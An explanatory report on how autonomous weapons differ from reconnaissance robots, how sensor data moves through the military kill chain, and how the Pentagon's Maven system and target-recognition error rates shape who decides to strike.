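# Autonomous Weapons and Reconnaissance Data: How Military Robots Inform Targeting and Who Decides to Strike

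## What are autonomous weapons, and how do they differ from reconnaissance robots?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by the person who switched it on. A reconnaissance robot is an uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel that gathers information about an enemy or an area and cannot attack. The two often share an airframe, cameras and recognition software, but only the autonomous weapon can use the information it collects to attack a target itself.

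Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees. Its camera records light and heat (sensing), and software compares the image with examples of known vehicles and labels the truck a missile launcher (identifying). A person or a program then chooses the truck as the target (selecting), and a missile launches or the drone itself dives at the truck (engaging). These four steps are part of what soldiers call the kill chain, which runs from finding a target to assessing the damage. However sophisticated it is, a machine that only senses and identifies is a reconnaissance robot, and one that also selects and engages targets without a person is an autonomous weapon.

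### Who selects the target

The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive kept its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon except for dropping the word "human" before "operator", and that it defines an operator as a person.

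Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, set out the usual meanings. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for human input before continuing. With a person on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself, but someone watches and can halt it. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in", supervised weapons to "on" and autonomous weapons to "out". This is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the Pentagon's directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too.

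If an analyst studies the footage and orders a missile strike on the truck, a person is in the loop, even though the missile steers itself. If the drone will attack in ten seconds unless its operator cancels, the operator is on the loop. If a crew launched the drone that morning to strike anything shaped like a launcher in a certain valley, nobody is in or on the loop, and nobody in the crew knew about this truck. That lack of knowledge is central to the account of autonomous weapons given by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. According to the ICRC, the user of such a weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, nor precisely where or when. The vehicle triggers the strike by matching a stored profile.

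Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, so an operator who picks the formation has selected the targets. A particular model of tank doesn't count, and picking one leaves the selection to the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a scenario where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's text doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or what responsibility the commander bears if they hit the wrong thing.

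A remotely piloted armed drone is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose its targets. The pilot of an American MQ-9 Reaper may sit thousands of kilometres away, but the pilot and crew watch the video, select the target and release the missile. The aircraft may fly between waypoints on autopilot, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states that autonomy in navigation does not make a system an autonomous weapon. The directive still covers armed remotely operated aircraft because a manufacturer can add autonomous functions to them.

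Engineers often use "automated" and "autonomous" to describe how complex a machine is. On the scale that Scharre and Horowitz describe, a tripwire or a toaster is automatic because it gives a simple mechanical response, and a programmable thermostat is automated because it follows more elaborate rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict by reading the code. There is no sharp boundary between these grades, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs. Complexity is also separate from the human role. A toaster and a landmine both run on simple switches with nobody in the loop, but they perform different tasks. It is therefore only useful to ask whether a machine is autonomous in a specific function. A drone can have sophisticated automated landing, tracking and image labelling and still leave every choice of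 target to a person, while a weapon with a very simple sensor can be autonomous in the sense that matters here, because no person chooses its target.

### What reconnaissance robots sense

Aircraft are the most familiar reconnaissance robots. A small quadcopter carries a daylight camera and often a thermal one, and stays up for perhaps half an hour. Larger aircraft such as the Reaper add radar that can map the ground through cloud and at night, and some carry receivers that locate the sources of radio or radar transmissions. A camera shows what the truck looks like, a thermal imager shows whether its engine has been running, a radar measures its size and movement, and a receiver detects it only if it transmits.

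Ground robots see much less, because walls, hills and vegetation block the view from a metre above the ground. Soldiers send them into buildings, tunnels and suspected minefields with cameras, microphones, laser rangefinders and sometimes detectors for chemicals or radiation. A tethered drone can provide a higher view. A photograph in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) shows the US Army's Origin, a ground vehicle, with a tethered drone that helps soldiers scout an area during an exercise. The caption calls the Origin an "autonomous weapons system", although it describes only scouting. The term is often used this loosely.

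At sea, surface craft carry radar, cameras and receivers for the identification signals that merchant ships broadcast. Undersea craft depend on sound, since light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Some send out sonar pulses to map the seabed and find mines, while others only listen for propellers and machinery. The fading of radio waves also limits how closely people can control undersea craft, which usually have to surface, or send data slowly by acoustic signal, before anyone ashore learns what they have found. An aircraft can stream video to its crew while a target is still there.

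The sensors on these reconnaissance robots measure the same things that trigger an autonomous weapon, so a thermal camera can be used for either reconnaissance or striking. The ICRC lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight and acoustic or electromagnetic signals as the inputs that such a weapon compares with its target profile, the generalised description of what it should hit.

### How a scout becomes a weapon

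The simplest way to turn a reconnaissance robot into a weapon is to change its payload. The US Air Force flew the Predator drone over the Balkans in the 1990s as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. In 2001 engineers fitted it with Hellfire missiles, and it flew combat missions in Afghanistan that autumn. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have armed shop-bought quadcopters with a grenade and a release clip. Changing the payload also changes the legal position, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous, but does apply once the platform carries a guided weapon.

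Software can turn a weapon that a person aims into one that selects its own targets, without changing how it looks. The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. By that account, the drone could operate as an autonomous weapon, but a combination of design and standard procedure makes it semi-autonomous in use.

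The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that *is intended to* engage only targets an operator has selected. An Altius with its approval step in place arguably fits both definitions, because the first depends on capability and the second on intended use. Scharre and Horowitz remove this overlap by using "intended" in both of their definitions, but then an outsider who examines the drone cannot tell which category it belongs to, and its owner can move it from one to the other with new orders or a software update.

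### Four hard cases

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees the target, only computer data, typically based on radar. Some missiles then fly to a point in the sky, switch on their seekers and home in on whatever fits their parameters. The Department of Defense classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the likelihood that the seeker will encounter only the targets the operator picked. Critics have objected that a seeker which finds its own target is selecting it. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, if so, autonomous weapons are some seventy years old, since the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Their reply is a fair point about the breadth of the critics' definition, but it is still odd that a missile's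 classification depends on how its crew behaves. It does so because a seeker that recognises only a class of aircraft cannot distinguish the intended target from another aircraft of the same type.

A **loitering munition** is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a target. The clearest example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and crashes into any that meets its criteria. Its sensor need not be more sophisticated than a missile's, but it can search for longer and over a wider area. Scharre and Horowitz give its range as 500 kilometres and its top speed as 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. By their figures, the HARM, a US missile that also attacks radars, covers 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and is airborne for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fires a HARM without a known radar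 in front of it wastes the missile, whereas a Harpy's crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar and leave the weapon to select one.

Calling a weapon a "loitering munition" does not establish that it is autonomous. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive. In other cases, the evidence of autonomy is disputed or second-hand. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating fighters autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Just Security treats the V2U as evidence that such weapons are no longer theoretical. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find only one operational loitering munition, the Harpy, and their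 remark that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today" now looks dated.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence system, combines a radar with a rapid-fire gun and can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a command. It is an autonomous weapon under both the American and ICRC definitions, and an operator-supervised one where a sailor can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems with similar supervised modes. These modes exist because an attack may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. The lack of time also weakens supervision, because the operator may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and only able to prevent another. These guns have stayed fairly uncontroversial because militaries use them narrowly. They fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people, and they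 defend a ship or base where a crew is present and can physically shut them down.

Some software only lists targets, such as a program that searches a day of drone footage and prints the coordinates of forty suspected launchers. Because it fires nothing, it falls outside both the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons, and the ICRC's definition, which leaves out such decision-support systems. But an officer who approves the forty entries has thereby "selected" them, and a missile sent to those coordinates is a semi-autonomous weapon whether the officer spent an hour on each entry or two seconds. The directive allows software to identify, cue and prioritise targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select, but it does not specify how much thought that decision requires. The definitions help least in this case, which may become the usual one. According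 to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes current practice as a human initiating actions and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Organisations classify weapons differently even when their definitions use nearly the same words. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense leaves them out of its directive. The ICRC also counts sensor-fused munitions, which scatter smaller charges that each home in on a vehicle. Scharre and Horowitz classify these as semi-autonomous because they fly so briefly that whoever launches them must already know which group of tanks is there.

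States have no agreed international definition, although a UN group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting one. The December version of its *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, recorded "identify" as one of the most contested points of a week of negotiation in 2025. The concern was that adding the word would narrow the definition. If a person identifies every launcher in a valley and a drone alone chooses which to hit, a definition that requires all three functions might not cover the drone. Reaching Critical Will reported that when the chair restored the word, he added a subparagraph to address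 that concern.

The experts' position on target groups is now close to the American one. According to a United Nations transcript, they understand a "specific group of targets" to mean one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. They still count a weapon as autonomous if it is left to search within a class of targets. The ICRC (2026) has urged states to keep the characterisation in the group's draft report and not to narrow it.

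### The rules that apply to every weapon

Users of any weapon must obey the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, and most of the argument over autonomy concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the strike if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. In the case of the truck under the trees, they must establish that it is a launcher and not a timber lorry,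 weigh the danger to anyone living beside it against the value of destroying it, and be ready to stop if a school bus pulls up. The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but that human commanders and combatants must make these legal judgments and remain accountable for them.

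## How does a robot's sensor data become a decision to strike?

The US military turns sensor data into a strike through its version of the kill chain, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Robots supply much of the data for finding, fixing, tracking and assessing, and a person makes the formal decision to strike at the target step. By then, software may have filtered out most of the sensor data, leaving the commander to choose from the rest.

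The main public account of the steps is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for operations that combine several services. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, so some details may have changed. It also restricts distribution of a more detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). Outsiders therefore know the order of the steps better than the procedures within them.

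### Planned and fleeting targets

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know exist. Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy army's fuel. Analysts study the refineries, depots and pipelines as a system and work out which parts matter most. Specialists calculate which weapons would do enough damage and estimate the civilian harm from each. The air, land and sea commands then nominate targets for attack, and planners merge the nominations into one ranked list. The joint commander approves, amends or rejects the list before units receive their orders. The process usually takes days, and research on a single target can take far longer.

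Dynamic targeting handles targets that planners did not select in time for the current cycle, such as a missile launcher that leaves a tunnel, fires and drives back inside long before the cycle ends. It normally takes place within the 24-hour period already under way. Even when a decision takes ten minutes, the staff rely on guidance that the commander issued days or weeks earlier about priorities, how to identify a target, who may approve a strike and how much risk to accept.

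Strikes on planned and fleeting targets tend to involve different mistakes. A planner with a week can ask for a second sensor, an informant's report or a lawyer's opinion, but the pictures may be out of date, and families may have moved into the depot for shelter. The crew watching the launcher has fresh pictures but little time to check them. To catch outdated information, US forces also run planned targets through the six steps shortly before an attack, and confirm, change or cancel the earlier decisions.

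### One truck through six steps

Planners have sent a drone over a valley because its roads and tree cover would suit missile launchers. The drone sends back video, and software marks any shape that resembles a known launcher, including the truck under the trees. The truck is a fleeting target, and at this stage US doctrine calls it an emerging target, a detection that deserves a closer look. A person decides whether to pursue it at once, pass it to the planners, keep watching, or drop it and perhaps add it to the list of things that forces must not strike. Someone may later correct the software if it has marked a timber lorry, but probably nobody will catch a launcher it has missed under a camouflage net, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look there.

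To fix the truck's position, operators point other sensors at it. A radar locates it more precisely, and a receiver picks up a radio signal from nearby. Software compares the time and place of these reports and, if they match closely enough, treats them as one object. The match may be wrong, since the radio could belong to a car eighty metres away. Two reports can also appear to confirm each other when both come from the same video. Analysts must then positively identify the truck, which they can do from its appearance, electronic emissions or other physical characteristics. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach.

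When the truck drives off, the drone tracks it. Software predicts where the truck will be in the next frame and links each new sighting to the last one. People decide which sensors stay on the truck, and which other searches must stop as a result. If they lose the truck, they normally have to fix it again, and possibly find it again. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the loss. For example, two trucks might enter a tunnel and the software might pick up the wrong one at the far end. The screen would still show an unbroken track, with the original truck's positive identification attached to the other truck.

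The decision to attack comes at the target step. Most of the new data at this point concerns the truck's surroundings, including nearby buildings and places that are off limits, and the friendly aircraft and weapons available. The staff check that the truck meets the commander's criteria and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Software can rank the available weapons and calculate the likely damage. An officer with the necessary authority then approves or refuses the strike. The calculations can be done correctly and still mislead the officer if the information behind them is wrong or incomplete. If nobody has recorded the family in the farmhouse, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low. If the truck is carrying timber, the staff will not learn this by calculating the blast radius.

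At the engage step, the officer's approval becomes an order, which whoever fires must receive and understand. Software guides the missile while the crew keeps checking live video to confirm that the object in view is the one the officer approved. The scene can change between approval and impact, and if jamming cuts the link, the crew may be unable to see the change or respond to it.

After the strike, the drone films the target. Software can compare images from before and after, and an analyst makes a first estimate of the damage. Commanders generally don't order another attack based on that estimate alone, though they may after a confirmed miss. Smoke can hide a launcher that survived, a burning decoy can look like a destroyed target, and an overhead camera cannot see casualties under a roof. If engineers later use the footage to train software, a mistake at the assess step can also make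 future misidentifications more likely.

The steps often overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five by itself, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". With a Reaper, that could mean a few people watching one video feed. Having fewer handovers reduces the risk of garbling a coordinate, but it also means fewer people might notice that the truck is carrying logs.

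### More video than anyone can watch

An ordinary drone camera shows a small patch of ground in detail, while a wide-area sensor records something closer to a whole town. An analyst who learns of an explosion can then rewind the recording and see where the bomber's car came from. The US military used several of these sensors in Iraq and Afghanistan, including Constant Hawk, Gorgon Stare and ARGUS-IS (Autonomous Real-Time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance Imaging System). According to the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, no communications network then in prospect could feasibly carry everything such sensors recorded at full resolution, even without enemy jamming.

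A camera with a billion pixels that takes ten pictures a second, using one byte per pixel, would produce 80 gigabits of data every second. A radio link that carries 200 megabits a second, which is fast for an aircraft, would have to be 400 times faster to keep up. Compression closes part of the gap, but heavy compression removes the fine detail that distinguishes a launcher from a lorry. The board found that sensors were improving faster than the links, and even than computer processors.

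Sending all the data to the ground would only move the problem to the analysts. In 2016 they were still reviewing video by eye, and most of it contained nothing relevant. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. It also quotes an estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep pace with its own satellites in 2022, and the Pentagon's drones and satellites collect far more.

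The Defense Science Board proposed moving the first stage of analysis onto the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft about the size of a business jet would process its own sensor data, rank the results and transmit only what mattered to the mission, using the low-bandwidth links likely to keep working in a contested area. The board recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, work with Air Force laboratories to adapt existing ground-station software, at an estimated cost of $80 million over three years. It suggested demonstrating the system by finding and tracking surface-to-air missiles during Red Flag, a large Air Force exercise.

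The proposal aimed for a likelihood "greater than 90 percent" that target information would reach the real-time stream. This would have been a demanding standard for a narrow link, but it still allowed the software to leave out nearly one target in ten. It also set no limit on false alarms, so a program with enough bandwidth could have met the goal by transmitting every truck in the valley, launchers included. The report also gives a success rate of over 90 percent for an earlier ground-based Air Force system that automatically detected moving people and vehicles. That figure isn't comparable to the proposal's goal, because detecting movement is much easier than establishing that something is a target.

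Besides saving bandwidth, processing on board lets an aircraft turn its camera towards something interesting at once, without waiting for someone on the ground to notice it, and lets several aircraft divide an area between them. Some ground sensors and undersea craft were already processing their own data in 2016. The disadvantage is that analysts on the ground cannot examine a picture that never leaves the aircraft. The board urged the military to keep the underlying data, mainly so that engineers could recalibrate and retrain the software. Analysts could also search those recordings for missed targets, but probably only after the aircraft had landed.

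### From objects to threats

Combining reports from several sensors is called data fusion, and the Defense Science Board divided it into three levels. Level 1 estimates which objects are present, where they are and how they are moving. Level 2 estimates how those objects form units, groups or events, and how these relate to one another. Level 3 estimates the threat they pose, including what the enemy intends and how that could affect friendly plans.

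For the truck, a level 1 result might be "a vehicle shaped like a launcher, at these coordinates, heading north at 20 kilometres an hour". Even this involves inference, because software has to match a hot spot and a radar echo to the same vehicle. But a sensor can measure each part of the result, so an analyst who doubts it can order another look.

At level 2, software or an analyst concludes that this truck, two others and a mast on the hill are a missile battery preparing to fire. Sensors don't detect this directly, so the conclusion depends on knowing how the enemy usually arranges its vehicles. The same three trucks and mast could be a quarry with a telephone tower. More pictures may not settle which it is, because the doubt is about what the trucks are doing together.

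Level 3 is the judgment that the battery threatens a particular port tonight. That judgment depends partly on physical facts, such as whether the port is within the missiles' range. It also depends on what the enemy commander plans to do, which may change before morning, and on friendly plans, since the threat matters much less if no ships are due at the port. Often the only way to be certain is to wait and see whether the missiles launch, which the strike is meant to prevent.

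Errors at one level carry over into the next. Suppose software identifies each of the three trucks correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get all three right about 73 percent of the time. If analysts who have the trucks right identify the battery correctly 80 percent of the time, and those who also have the battery right judge its intentions correctly 70 percent of the time, the whole chain is correct about 41 percent of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, and context can help. Three vehicles parked in the pattern of a missile battery are more likely to be launchers than one vehicle alone. But an analyst who identifies the trucks as launchers because they seem to form a battery, and then treats that identification as further evidence of a battery, is counting the same evidence twice.

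The levels matter even more when the target is a person. A camera may show a man carrying a rifle, which is a level 1 observation. Telling whether he belongs to an armed group or is guarding his sheep requires knowing about his relationships and behaviour, and how the legal rule of distinction applies to him depends largely on the answer. The Pentagon was already paying for research beyond level 1 at the time. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, a budget document for fiscal 2016, describes software to pick targets out of clutter, track them over wide areas and identify "threat networks".

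### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone imagery, according to GovConWire, a trade publication. Its founding director was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which makes software for combining data, became the main contractor. Early Maven software labelled objects of interest in video so that analysts didn't have to search every frame. This is level 1 work and mostly helps with the find step.

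According to DefenseScoop (2026), the program's software grew from identifying objects to putting data on shared maps, tracking targets and recommending available weapons. The name "Maven" covers several Pentagon efforts, including the software that recognises objects. Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform on which users see that software's results alongside other information. The two have had different owners. Around 2022 the Pentagon divided the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, and its Chief Digital and AI Office. The NGA made its part, NGA Maven, a program of record (one with its own line in the defence budget) in November 2023, as Defense Daily reported.

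Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used a version of the Smart System that drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, which the system combines on one map. Recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and users can check its labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a box, and the system shows nearby aircraft or weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system. CSIS lists target management and planning for deliberate strikes among the platform's functions, so it can be used for planned targets as well as fleeting ones.

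Selecting a box in effect turns a detection into a target nomination. Before the Smart System, someone had to carry the detection from one program to another, a process that involved eight or nine systems, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that he later put the number Maven replaced at "six, eight, ten". Cukor, a founder of Maven, has estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, which explains why users welcomed the change. The old arrangement did have an accidental benefit, because each transfer between systems gave another person a reason to look at the detection.

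In a memo dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a program of record as well. The memo also moved oversight from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters story in The Business Standard. By then the military was using Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request seeks $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a companion program, the Joint Fires Network. According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), an increase of more than $1.5 billion is meant to widen access across the services.

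The number of users has grown quickly. In May 2025 the director of the NGA counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven (Breaking Defense, 2025). In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The two officials may not have counted the same thing. NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

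Much of Maven's use may be ordinary staff work, so these figures don't mean that 100,000 people are choosing targets. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, having previously limited it to certain units on a secret network. Marines now use a Maven application for situation reports they used to file manually, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day. Still, a clerk's report and a drone's video can now end up on the same map, and an error in either can affect a target nomination.

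How well the system works is much harder to establish from public documents. CSIS writes that it can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but offers no public error rates to support the claim about rigour. Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability in his memo, according to Bloomberg (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated how the NGA integrated Maven, but the public entry for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows only that the final report and its single recommendation are classified, and that the recommendation remains open.

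### Language models

Palantir has added large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on the organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions without writing code. Another tool uses a searchable library of policy to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

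The same models can also support targeting. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, has said that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. In the Defense Science Board's terms, this takes the software from level 1 into levels 2 and 3, where sensors offer the least direct evidence. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the truck inside it, but a written explanation that the truck belongs to a battery preparing to attack a port is harder to check, because the analyst has to find out which detections it was based on and whether they support the conclusion.

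Much of the public evidence about these tools comes from Palantir or people who worked on Maven. In a 2023 demonstration of planned capabilities, an analyst in an invented scenario asks an assistant about enemy forces and receives proposed courses of action. News reports have since described the military using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, through Maven in the war with Iran, but they do not show how often a commander has relied on a model's account of what an enemy intended.

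The choice of model has become a dispute about weapons. Claude was the first model from a leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted permission for "any lawful use", responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision on 25 September, although a court in San Francisco had ruled the other way in August, according to *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic in Maven. CSIS had earlier found it unclear which company's model would replace Claude there. The Pentagon has signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for classified work.

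### What the commander doesn't see

A recommendation can largely settle a decision before the person responsible makes it. Suppose the valley holds ten launchers and hundreds of other vehicles. Software on the drone reports nine of the launchers and, by mistake, a few timber lorries. A program on the ground ranks the reports, and the commander sees the top five. The commander can reject a lorry, ask for another picture or refuse to strike, but has no reason to ask about the tenth launcher or vehicles ranked below fifth, because the screen doesn't show them. Human review is therefore better at removing false targets than at recovering real ones that the software missed.

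This is dangerous for civilians as well as militarily inconvenient. Software trained to find launchers may have no label for a family collecting firewood. If it sends only small images of possible targets to save bandwidth, the family may be just outside the frame. Even a conscientious officer will then weigh civilian harm against military advantage with incomplete information. Maven can show information about civilian populations on the same map, according to CSIS, but this helps only if someone has collected the information and it is still correct.

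The software's first guess also affects what evidence operators collect next. Once it marks the truck, they point a radar and a second camera at it, while nobody gathers anything on the unmarked vehicle a kilometre away. After an hour, the file on the truck holds twenty images and a long track. This can look like strong evidence that the truck is a launcher, but the file is large mostly because the software marked the truck early. The order in which a screen lists weapons can also affect which one a commander chooses. If the list is sorted by time to strike, a commander who wants the smallest warhead has to search for it.

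CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the decision to strike now takes shape in the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and directs weapons, and that the Pentagon should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. The paper proposes extending the official definition of an autonomous weapon to software that meets the same test, such as a program that commands a swarm by itself. The wider definition would probably not cover Maven as the Pentagon has demonstrated it, because a user picks the target and orders the strike. Nor would it cover a program that only narrows a thousand vehicles to five possible targets, however much that program influenced the choice.

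Commanders had incomplete information before computers, too. Tired analysts missed vehicles, staff officers left awkward details out of briefings, and a great deal of video went unwatched. Software that examines every frame may well find launchers, and perhaps civilians, that people would have missed. But a commander can ask an analyst what else was in the area and why it was left out. To find that out when software does the filtering, someone has to keep the rejected footage and check a sample of it, which takes up some of the analysts' time that the software was supposed to save.

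## How often does machine identification of targets fail, and why?

Published success rates for American target-recognition software range from about 25 to 80 percent, depending largely on how closely the scene resembled the pictures the software was trained on. Few of the figures cover false alarms, so a commander can't use them to estimate how likely it is that a truck marked as a launcher really is one. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe better training data and faster retraining but contain almost no error rates.

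### Detection, false alarms and precision

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the software finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. An officer looking at an alert mostly needs to know the precision, but it is the hardest of the three to quote honestly because it depends on how rare the targets are.

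Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. A detector correctly flags 90 percent of the launchers, or 45, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,950 vehicles, or about 100. Its precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, is therefore about 31 percent. The other flagged vehicles are lorries, buses or something else harmless. The detector still classifies about 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5 percent correctly but find no launchers.

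If the same drone flies over a missile depot where 50 of the 100 vehicles are launchers, the detector again gives 45 correct alerts, but an average of only 0.5 false ones. Its precision rises to about 99 percent, although the software and error rates are the same. A manufacturer that tests on pictures, half of which show launchers, can truthfully report that figure, but a unit searching a busy road will get closer to 31 percent.

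A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a radar with the same error rates also checks every vehicle, and analysts see only those that both sensors flag. They would see about 40 of the launchers and one false alarm, so precision would rise to about 98 percent, but they would miss about ten launchers instead of the five that the camera alone missed. If analysts can't accept that many misses, they could look at every vehicle that either sensor flags. They would then miss hardly any launchers but face about 200 false alarms.

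The jump to 98 percent also requires the errors to be independent: a lorry that fools the camera must be no more likely than any other lorry to fool the radar. Decoys break this condition because the enemy builds them to fool both. An inflatable launcher with a heater and metal reflectors can look like a real one in daylight, in infrared and on radar. Shared training data has a similar effect. If two programs learned from the same images, and none showed a lorry carrying long pipes, both may mistake one for a launcher. The table shows what happens when analysts require two sensors or programs to agree but the errors overlap. In its last row, each sensor mistakes a decoy for a launcher 90 percent of the time.

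| Arrangement | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Two, with independent errors | about 40 | 1 | 98% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | about 40 | about 50 | 45% |
| Two, with 200 decoys added to the road | about 40 | about 163 | 20% |

If a road has enough decoys, two sensors that agree can be less reliable than one sensor on a road with none. Engineers have to test both sensors on the same vehicles, including some that a clever opponent has prepared, because separate tests don't show how far the sensors' errors overlap.

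### What the published tests found

Maven's first software for combat labelled video from ScanEagle drones. A week into its trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. Kraus (2026) gives a much less favourable account in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. It later helped somewhat, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Still, more than half of its detections were wrong.

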